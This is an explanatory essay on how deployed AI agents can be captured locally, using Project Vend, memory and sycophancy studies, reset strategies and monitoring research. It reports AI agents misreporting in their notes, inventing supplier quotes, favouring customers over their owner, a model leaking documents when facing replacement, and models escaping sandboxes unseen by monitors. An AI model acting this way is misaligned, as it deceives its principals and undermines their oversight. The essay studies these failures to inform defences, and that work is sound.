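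Company audits have much better records, but the successor is less independent. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires accounting firms to rotate the partners who lead the audits of listed companies. France, Germany and Italy also made partner rotation compulsory. The new partner normally comes from the same firm and shares in its profits. Reporting an old mistake may embarrass a colleague, upset a client and expose the firm to a lawsuit. A partner from another firm would have less reason to keep quiet, but would have to learn about the company from the beginning.

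Even an independent successor can adopt the predecessor's view of the job. An official with something to hide can use a briefing to explain away a suspicious loan or steer the successor away from a file. A principal can limit this risk by having the successor examine the records and write down any questions before meeting the predecessor.

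## How deployed AI agents can be captured locally

A new audit partner has no history with the client but also differs from the previous partner in ability and temperament, so it is hard to tell how much the history mattered. The principal of an AI agent can make a cleaner comparison by starting an otherwise identical copy without the history. This makes local capture easier to define for AI agents than for officials, although most of the evidence so far comes from laboratory tests.

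### The parts of an agent in a post

An AI agent is built around a model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed while the agent works. The rest of the agent is text the model reads and tools it uses.

In 2025 Anthropic put one of its Claude models in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. It ran the experiment, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. Staff nicknamed the model Claudius. The table lists the parts of the setup, as Anthropic described them.

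| Part | In the shop | Did it change in the post? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Those of Claude Sonnet 3.7 | No |
| Instructions | Stock the shop, set prices, avoid bankruptcy | Only if Anthropic or Andon Labs changed them |
| Context | Recent messages and search results | Constantly |
| Stored memory | Notes on matters such as balances and expected cash flow | Whenever the agent wrote a note |
| Tools and files | Web search, email, the checkout's price list | The prices did |
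| Dealings with others | Customers on Slack, an office messaging service, and Andon Labs staff who restocked the shelves | Constantly |

Claudius needed notes because the shop's full history was too long for its context window. Customers could not change its weights or instructions, but they could influence almost everything else.

### Capture or a flaw in the weights?

An AI agent is locally captured when it starts to favour the people or agents it deals with over its principal because of what it has accumulated while in its post. A flaw in the weights, by contrast, is present from the first day and in every copy. For example, a shopkeeper agent that gives a discount to the first customer who asks has a flaw, but it has been captured if it starts doing so only after a customer's false claim has entered its notes.

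An agent can have both problems. Suppose it now grants 60 percent of discount requests, while a fresh copy with the same weights and instructions grants 45 percent of the same requests. The 15-point difference is due to what the agent has accumulated, and the other 45 points would be there without it.

If the company trains the agent further on material from the post, the weights change too. If this training shifts the agent in favour of local people, the shift still counts as capture, because a copy with the original weights would not show it.

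An agent can change in many harmless ways while in a post. When a customer asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, the AI shopkeeper Claudius quickly found two suppliers. Remembering such requests helps the owner as well as the customers.

Forgetting can also look like capture. Luna, a later Andon Labs agent, manages a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one employee there arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and for months it issued warnings and arranged extra training but went no further, as a manager who had grown too fond of the employee might. When Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and reassess the employee, it recommended dismissal, which suggests that it had not been protecting the employee. But the request may also have hinted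 at the answer the lab expected, and an agent too eager to please would have followed the hint.

### Project Vend

Claudius's customers were Anthropic employees, and many of them enjoyed trying to make it misbehave. They talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, which other customers used to lower prices it had already quoted them. Claudius also gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that a 25 percent staff discount made little sense in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

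One customer's discount became a precedent for the next, which looks like capture because a fresh copy would not have known about the earlier codes. Claudius's later return to offering discounts is harder to classify. It may have resumed out of habit even though the good reason it had been given to stop was still in its context, or it may have forgotten its decision to stop because that had dropped out of its context and notes. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to agree to requests immediately, which would be a flaw in the weights.

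Some of the shop's failures had nothing to do with loyalty. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. Taking the order would have pleased both the customer and the owner. The shop's steepest loss came from buying metal cubes and selling them for less than they had cost.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and it was instructed to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. It also had a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set targets and had to approve financial decisions.

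After the manager, Seymour Cash, arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved. Better instructions also helped reduce discounts, as did staff growing tired of asking for them. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved roughly eight in nine. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of this manager. The two agents used the same underlying model and shared many blind spots.

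Anthropic then let journalists at The Wall Street Journal try the system in their newsroom. The journalists talked the agent into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). They had not dealt with the agent for long, which suggests that the weakness was already in the model.

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doubted that humans could run the office machine much better. He has an interest in the technology's success, but a test by about 25 Fortune journalists gives his view some support. One of them used AI to forge a letter on hotel stationery, naming senior colleagues, to make a request look official. Andon Labs' newer agent, Vendo, refused the request.

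Anthropic's two reports do not describe giving the same requests to a fresh copy of Claudius, so nobody can say exactly how much of its generosity developed on the job. Most of it probably came from the model's weights.

### Long conversations

Laboratory tests can separate the two causes because researchers can ask the same model the same question with and without a history. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) first asked models their positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions. Each model then debated the topic with another model that took the opposite side, and answered again. The researchers also tested conduct by having models choose between actions that implied a position, much as booking a vegan restaurant implies support for veganism. In a separate test, models read long political texts and answered political questions.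 The table shows how often the models' answers changed.

| Model | Stated position, after debate | Choice of action, after debate | Stated position, after reading | Choice of action, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |

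Some answers might have changed anyway when the researchers asked a second time. This probably explains little of GPT-5's shift, because only 1.7 percent of its stated political positions changed after it researched a topic online, although that figure comes from different questions.

In another test of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, one model tried to persuade the other over two to ten rounds. Stated positions shifted mostly in the early rounds, but choices of action kept changing as the conversation grew longer. A principal who checks on an agent by asking for its views could therefore miss that its actions are still changing.

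These results show that a conversation can change a model's conduct, but not that the model was captured. The other debater had nothing to gain, and a model may be right to change its mind after a good argument. Ten rounds of debate are also very different from a year of dealings with the same supplier.

### Stored memory and user profiles

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users when it should not. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing a user makes a model more sycophantic. For two weeks, 38 American college students asked a chatbot their ordinary questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then had five models give advice on personal disputes, with and without access to these conversations or a short profile based on them.

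User profiles increased agreement by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT 4.1 Mini. They made no significant difference for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, although Llama became 25 percent more agreeable when given the user's conversations themselves. Llama also became 15 percent more agreeable when given artificial conversations that did not come from the user, so not all of the effect depended on information about the user.

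A larger test also supports this. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on messages from a set of 3,298 designed to elicit agreement with invented users. They counted agreement as a failure only where the model should have corrected or challenged the user. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the failure rate by 7 percentage points. Conversations with a different invented user also raised it, while a long analytical text slightly lowered it. The models may therefore have been responding partly to a friendly, personal style of conversation rather than to a particular person.

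The largest effects come from software that condenses conversations into short notes. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked the model a related question. They gave the model either the full conversation or notes from one of three commercial memory systems. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 replaced an answer it had previously got right with the user's mistake.

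| What the model had | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate on moral questions rose from 1.6 percent with the full conversation to 40.2 percent with Mem0's notes. The main cause seems to be that the software tends to store the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. Mem0 kept an average of only 1.3 notes from each moral conversation, and it made almost no difference whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake or argued against it. But when the user admitted the mistake, the rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1 to 6.9 percent.

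The same mechanism could work against an employer. Suppose a supplier tells a purchasing agent that their contract waives penalties for late delivery. The agent disputes this and cites the clause, but the memory software stores only "the contract waives late penalties". A month later, the agent reads this note in a new session and pays the supplier in full for a late delivery. A clerk in a Qing yamen could have done the same by copying out a petitioner's claim and omitting the magistrate's objection.

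The experiments did not test a situation like this example. In all three studies, the user was the person the assistant was supposed to help, so an assistant that endorsed a mistake was failing that person rather than serving someone else. The studies show that stored text about people can pull a model towards those people's views. It is reasonable to infer that customers' claims would pull an agent away from its owner in the same way.

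Memory can also improve an agent's judgement. When the user had been right and the model wrong, the stored notes led the model to the correct answer on 72 to 87 percent of moral questions. An agent therefore needs to know whose claims to trust, just as a new magistrate had to learn which of his runners to believe.

### False entries in memory

Agents sometimes put false entries in their own records. At the end of March 2025, Claudius began claiming to be a person and told customers it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer. Its notes then recorded a meeting that never took place, in which Anthropic's security staff explained that someone had modified it as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave this explanation to staff and returned to normal. During Fortune's test, Vendo noted that it had obtained items when it had not, and had to rush-order everything the night before the journalists' conference.

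Both entries made the agent's conduct look better than it was, but confusion explains them at least as well as self-interest does. They matter because a later session may have no other record of what happened.

Other people can also supply the falsehood. During a vote on a name for Claudius's manager, Claudius accepted without evidence an employee's claim that a whole section of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". When someone then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir was now chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in. *OP-Bench* (2026), which tests assistants with stored memory, checks for a related failure, in which a model confirms a user's false memory even though its records contain no such thing.

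A supplier could exploit an agent by getting it to record, falsely, that the owner had approved higher prices. If the owner never read the agent's notes, the supplier might profit for months. Project Vend shows that an agent can accept such a claim, but the months of profit are conjecture.

### Training on local approval

Companies train models to produce answers that people or other models rate highly. If an agent ran a shop and the ratings came from its customers, it would presumably score better by being generous than by being careful.

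Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared ratings from different groups of people. In Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two answers, people tended to prefer the more agreeable answer. When the user had made a mistaken claim about morals or personal relationships, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by a margin of 23 percentage points. In another collection of ratings, from people in five countries, the margin was −2 points. Whether raters favour agreement therefore depends largely on who they are and what they are asked to judge.

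The researchers also trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with another model as the judge. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed especially likely to make the judge reward agreement. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with judges that played them down. Values chosen at random sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

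The effect is small, even though the researchers picked values likely to produce one. The judge was also not a customer who wanted something. Further training could plausibly capture a deployed agent, but these experiments do not test that directly.

### Familiar partners

Human officials often favour people they have worked with for years, but there is little sign that AI agents do. Claudius and Seymour Cash sometimes chatted all night and congratulated each other on "eternal transcendence", and Seymour Cash approved most of Claudius's requests. But Anthropic does not report that Seymour Cash became more lenient as they exchanged more messages, and two copies of one model may agree from the start.

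Some newer evidence points the other way. In a simulated market run by Andon Labs, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces with rival businesses, compared with two for a GPT model, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds. It ranks second on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulated year of running a vending business, with an average final balance of about $11,200. The score depends only on that balance, so a model gets no credit for treating a partner well.

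An agent under strong pressure to make a profit may cheat the people it deals with instead of serving them. This is a different failure from local capture, as it was when Roman governors plundered their provinces.

### How the routes to capture differ from those of human officials

An AI agent has no family or pension, so kinship and most ordinary bribes should have little influence on it. But it depends heavily on other people for information. A nuclear inspector can walk around the plant, whereas Claudius had to rely largely on messages from people who wanted something from it.

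Agents may also face far more attempts at persuasion. In a hypothetical example, if an argument for free goods has a 1 percent chance of working on each independent attempt, a customer who tries 200 times has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the agent starts every conversation afresh, each success ends with the conversation, but if it records that the customer is entitled to free goods, one success may be enough for every later visit.

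Copies of an agent also share its weaknesses. Among a hundred bank inspectors, a few will be immune to flattery, and one of them may eventually check a branch where a colleague gave in to it. But many of the arguments that work on one copy of a model are likely to work on the others, so a customer in London who finds one can pass it on to customers in New York. Seymour Cash's approvals suggest that a second copy may give little protection.

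### Does capture matter beside flaws in training?

On one view, local capture is a minor problem because most of an agent's failures begin with its training. Anthropic thought Claudius and its colleagues made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". If so, a fresh copy would have been just as generous. The Wall Street Journal's experience supports this view, and GPT 5.1's results suggest that better models may resist the influence of a user's profile.

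The memory experiments are the best evidence that weights alone don't determine how an agent behaves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted a user's moral mistake 1.6 percent of the time in one condition and 40.2 percent in another, with the same weights in both. All five models that Bensal and colleagues tested became more sycophantic with stored memory. They included GPT-5.2, a successor to the model that Jain and colleagues had found unaffected, which suggests that resistance in one test may not carry over to another.

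The two explanations are partly compatible, since the weights determine how strongly a model reacts to what it reads. But the distinction matters for testing and for choosing a remedy. Testing an agent with an empty memory can reveal that it gives discounts too freely, but not that six months of notes about one supplier will lead it to pay invoices it should dispute. Replacing an agent with a fresh copy leaves any flaw in the weights in place.

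Better training would probably have helped an agent like Claudius more than clearing its notes. Capture could matter more for an agent that deals with the same few people for years and relies on condensed notes about them. A company could measure capture by regularly giving a long-serving agent and a fresh copy the same requests and checking whether their decisions diverge. Andon Market would be a good place to start, since Luna has managed people there for months and has already forgotten one of its own rules.

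## Which resets counter local capture in AI agents

If a company finds that its long-serving AI agent decides differently from a fresh copy, it can replace the agent in minutes, whereas a ruler who recalled a governor had to choose a replacement and wait for him to travel. But the fresh copy may read the same files and deal with the same people as the old agent, so the company needs to know which parts of the capture each reset removes.

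### A purchasing agent after twelve weeks

In this invented case, a bakery chain uses an AI agent to buy cardboard boxes from three suppliers. In the first week, the agent asks all three for quotes and picks the cheapest. By the twelfth, it gives four-fifths of its orders to one supplier, Harlow, at prices about 9 percent above the lowest available. Five things keep this going:

- The agent's current session contains a friendly exchange with Harlow's sales representative about next month's order.
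- Its stored memory contains a note that a rival's boxes split in the rain. The representative told it this, and nobody checked.
- The agent has added a rule to the chain's shared purchasing guide that lets buyers skip comparison quotes for orders under $5,000.
- The representative has learned that the agent usually gives way when she warns that a delay would leave staff with nothing to pack the bread in.
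- The warehouse manager likes Harlow because its drivers stack the boxes in the storeroom, which saves him an hour a week.

### What each reset removes

*Ending the session* clears the context, so the agent loses the exchange about next month's order. But at the start of the next session it reads its notes and avoids the rival again.

*Clearing stored memory* deletes all the notes, including useful ones such as which branches can't take early deliveries. The chain also has to end the session, because an agent that still has the conversation in its context can write the same note again. *Reviewing* the notes lets the chain keep the useful ones, but the reviewer has to recognise the false one, which is hard because it looks like an ordinary fact about cardboard.

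*Moving the agent to other clients* is possible if the chain hires it from a firm that supplies agents to many companies. The agent stops dealing with Harlow, but it may still avoid the same rival when it buys for a hospital, unless someone deletes its notes. Governments moved officials partly to keep their general experience in state service. An AI model's general skills are in its weights, which every copy has, so there is little reason to move an agent instead of replacing it.

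*Starting a fresh copy* means running the same model with its original weights and instructions, an empty context and no notes. Restoring the original weights undoes any extra training on the chain's records. But the fresh copy reads the shared guide on its first morning and so skips the comparison quotes.

*Installing a new model version* changes the weights, so the representative's warning about the bread may stop working. But if the chain gives the new version the old notes, that version will avoid the rival from the first day.

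*Using a stand-in* means having a second copy do the work for, say, two weeks while the first has no access, like a bank's required absence. The chain has to cut off the first agent's messages and files and suspend any repeat orders it has scheduled. The stand-in should work without the first agent's notes or its additions to the guide. If the stand-in buys mostly from the rival and nobody complains about split boxes, the chain has good reason to look into the earlier orders. But a stand-in can only detect capture, and an agent that returns with its memory intact will carry on as before.

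| Reset used alone | Current conversation | Agent's notes | Shared guide | Representative's knowledge | Manager's preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the session | Removed | Stay | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Clear the notes | Stays | Removed | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Review the notes | Stays | Removed if the reviewer spots the error | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Move the agent | Removed | Leave with the agent | Stays | Stays | Stays |
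| Start a fresh copy | Removed | Removed | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Install a new version | Removed | Stay | Stays | May become useless | Stays |
| Use a stand-in, then bring the agent back | Returns | Return | Stays | Stays | Stays |

The chain therefore has to restore the guide separately, whichever reset it chooses. Resetting the agent also doesn't change the manager, who can tell every new copy that Harlow is the usual supplier, much as clerks in a Qing yamen could steer each new magistrate. But he has a fair reason to prefer Harlow, and the chain could include his hour in the comparison by asking all three suppliers to quote for delivery with stacking.

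The representative also gets better at winning over the agent with practice. If the first copy took her twelve weeks and the next takes only two, an agent that the chain replaces every twelve weeks will be captured for ten of them.

The table is based on reasoning about what each step removes. The closest experiments tested session resets, memory and self-review, mostly in coding, search and question answering. None tested moving a captured agent to another client, giving its post to a new model version or using a stand-in to expose favouritism.

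### Session resets and handover notes

In February 2023 Microsoft limited conversations with its Bing chatbot to five turns, after longer ones had produced hostile and erratic replies. Such a limit would make an agent useless for long tasks, so developers now let agents work for hours and look for ways to carry information forward.

In a post on long-running coding agents, Anthropic describes two methods. *Compaction* summarises the earlier part of a conversation so that the same agent can continue. A *context reset* starts a new agent with an empty context and a handover note on the state of the work and the next steps. Anthropic needed full resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because compaction alone did not stop its "context anxiety", a tendency to hurry to finish tasks as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context. Compaction is probably also less effective against capture, since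 a summary can include a supplier's claim but omit the agent's objection, as sometimes happened with commercial memory software.

Handover notes can be elaborate. According to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), Anthropic had one agent write a list of features, start a progress file and set up a record of changes to the code. Another agent then added to the software session by session, leaving the code in good order each time.

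Notes like these give AI agents an advantage over human officials at a handover. Much of what a loan officer knows about a borrower never reaches the file, but most of what an agent learns in its post is already text, so the principal can check it before passing it on. A programmer can test whether a feature works. The bakery chain can compare a note about late deliveries with its warehouse records, and delete the note about split boxes if nobody can produce a split box. Some soft information, such as a note that a salesman seemed nervous about his stock, may be valuable, but the chain has no record to check it against.

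Reminding an agent of its role is a simpler alternative to ending the session. *AI YOU Town* (2026) had models play characters for 100 turns. Models given periodic reminders scored 4.72 out of 5 for staying in character, compared with 3.88 for those with fixed instructions and the full history. An AI judge gave the scores, and playing a character is easier to assess than loyalty to an employer. A reminder also leaves the supplier's messages in the context.

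The context anxiety largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, so Anthropic dropped the resets and ran its coding agents in one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cites this as an example of how assumptions about a model's weaknesses become outdated. Dropping the resets made sense for coding, but in a purchasing agent it could remove an unintended safeguard against capture. A company that also wants resets to prevent capture should record that reason.

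### What clearing memory costs

Clearing all of an agent's memory can greatly reduce its performance. *AI YOU Town* also tested models on 300 questions, many of which depended on information from several earlier sessions. Without stored memory, average scores fell by about a third. GPT-5.4 scored 0.628 with memory and 0.417 without it, while Qwen-3.6-Max dropped from 0.641 to 0.429. The questions were about the past, so this is probably close to the largest drop that clearing memory would cause.

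Keeping the whole history in the context works much less well than keeping organised notes. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which agents worked on linked tasks over several sessions. Agents with an active memory completed over 80 percent of the tasks, while those that relied on a long context alone completed about 45 percent.

However, removing clutter from an agent's context can improve its performance. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a technique that drops old tool results the agent can fetch again but keeps a record that it fetched them. Anthropic's *Building agents for financial services* reports that this technique improved results on an internal search test by 29 percent, or by 39 percent when combined with stored memory.

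The content of an agent's memory may matter more than its size. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) compared three kinds of lasting memory with a design called anti-persistence and averaged the results over nine combinations of test and model.

| Memory design | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Records of earlier attempts | 53.5% |
| General lessons inferred from earlier attempts | 49.0% |
| Both records and lessons | 49.3% |
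| Anti-persistence | 59.9% |

Agents that stored lessons did worse than those that stored only records in seven of the nine combinations. For the bakery, the date of a late delivery is a record and "avoid this supplier" is a lesson. A supplier can influence a lesson more easily than a delivery date. The chain could keep the records, delete the lessons and let a fresh copy draw its own conclusions. The experiment suggests that this would hardly reduce performance, but it did not measure loyalty.

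The chain also has to delete the notes itself, because asking the agent to forget them may not work. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested a GPT-5.6 Luna agent that kept its whole history in its context. The agent scored 84.4 percent on remembering but only 26.8 percent on forgetting.

A fresh copy with access to shared memory could pick up Harlow's claim about the rival from another of the chain's buyers. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes agents that share what they have learned with each other. Their memories are files that developers can export and manage, so a company can inspect them.

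Reviewers of notes need testing too. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) sets out an experiment that adds outdated, contradictory and irrelevant records to agents' memories at known rates to measure the harm they do. The chain could likewise plant ten false notes and count how many its reviewer finds.

### When a copy checks its own work

The most convenient reviewer is another copy of the same model. It may be lenient for two reasons, and a new session removes only one of them.

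A model judges its work more generously in the conversation where it did the work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate code and other actions for correctness or risk. The models gave the same action a better rating when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new session. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve insecure code that it had written after reading a planted instruction.

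The models also became worse at telling good work from bad. In a coding test, the model rated a correct solution above an incorrect one about 99 percent of the time in a new session, but 89 percent of the time when it wrote and rated the code in the same response. Telling a model in a new session that it had written the code made little difference, so ending the session before the review should remove most of this leniency. However, the tasks were simple, and Khullar and colleagues did not study realistic work over many turns.

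The other reason is that models tend to prefer answers like their own, even when they don't know who wrote them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, unlabelled and in random order. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did, and all eight favoured their own answers. Revealing who had written each answer reduced the gap by only about 0.09 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the gap was about half as large.

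*Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier findings that models also favour answers from their own model family or from models that work in similar ways. A fresh copy of the bakery's agent may therefore accept the old agent's reasons for choosing Harlow because it would have given the same ones.

A second reviewer helps less when it shares the first one's blind spots. Suppose each reviewer misses one bad order in five. If their blind spots are unrelated, both will miss only 4 percent of bad orders. If the second reviewer is a copy that misses exactly the same orders as the first, both will miss 20 percent. Two copies will usually fall between these extremes.

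Careful instructions help a reviewing agent judge work more strictly. In Anthropic's coding project, agents confidently praised their own mediocre work. A separate reviewing agent was also lenient at first, finding real faults and then talking itself into approving the work anyway. It graded reasonably only after several rounds of changes to its instructions, but Anthropic found this far easier than making the working agent critical of itself. The bakery chain could also use a model from another developer, or compare the prices it paid with the quotes available that day.

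### Agents with no career to protect

The Argentine loan officers admitted to bad loans before a successor could find them, because being found out would have damaged their careers. An AI agent has no career to protect, so the bakery chain can't count on it to report the overpayments just because a replacement is due.

An approaching replacement could make an agent behave worse. Sonnet 4.5 became hasty rather than candid when it thought it was near the end of its context. Khullar and colleagues also used a simulation in which an AI assistant with access to company email faces replacement and can leak confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes leaked them. Neither case is an ordinary handover, but a company should test how its agent reacts to being replaced before telling it the date.

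A fresh copy that takes over from an AI agent has no career either, which is partly an advantage. A Qing magistrate who accepted a false account from his predecessor could hope that his own successor would do the same for him. A fresh copy doesn't need that favour, and nobody will blame it for its predecessor's orders.

The chain can also rerun old decisions. It could give a fresh copy of the agent the three quotes from week nine, without the representative's messages, and see which quote it picks. This requires a complete record of what the old agent read and did, which the agent must not be able to edit.

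### Monitoring and containment

Companies would need fewer resets if they could always see why an agent made a choice. They typically have one AI model monitor another's actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body that tests models before their release. In December 2026, AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

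According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model tested could solve only six-minute problems this way. Choosing a box supplier is much easier than competition mathematics, so an agent could probably favour Harlow without writing down why.

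AISI also had models try to break out of a *sandbox*, an environment that limits what they can access, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent figure is a poor guide to ordinary use because the model refused to try in 64 percent of its runs and AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

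Although these were not tests of captured agents, they strengthen the case for resetting agents on a schedule, because a scheduled reset does not depend on anyone noticing a problem. They also weaken the case for relying on an agent's own explanation of its choices when deciding whether to keep its notes.

Another response is to limit what an agent can do, whatever its motives. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that companies should treat advanced models much like powerful employees, who can make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He says companies should assume a model is compromised and enforce limits on its access and actions from outside the model. No model should be responsible for verifying its own work, every meaningful action should leave a record that nobody can tamper with, and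 an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. Nadella supports using models to check each other, but warns that a company may end up with one opaque system monitoring another.

The bakery could require three quotes for every purchase through its ordering software and allow only a manager to change the guide. The representative might still win the agent over, but she would gain less from it. Nadella compares the power to stop a model to an emergency brake, which helps only if someone sees a reason to pull it. An agent that chose Harlow from three genuine quotes, with a plausible explanation each time, might never give anyone a reason to stop it.
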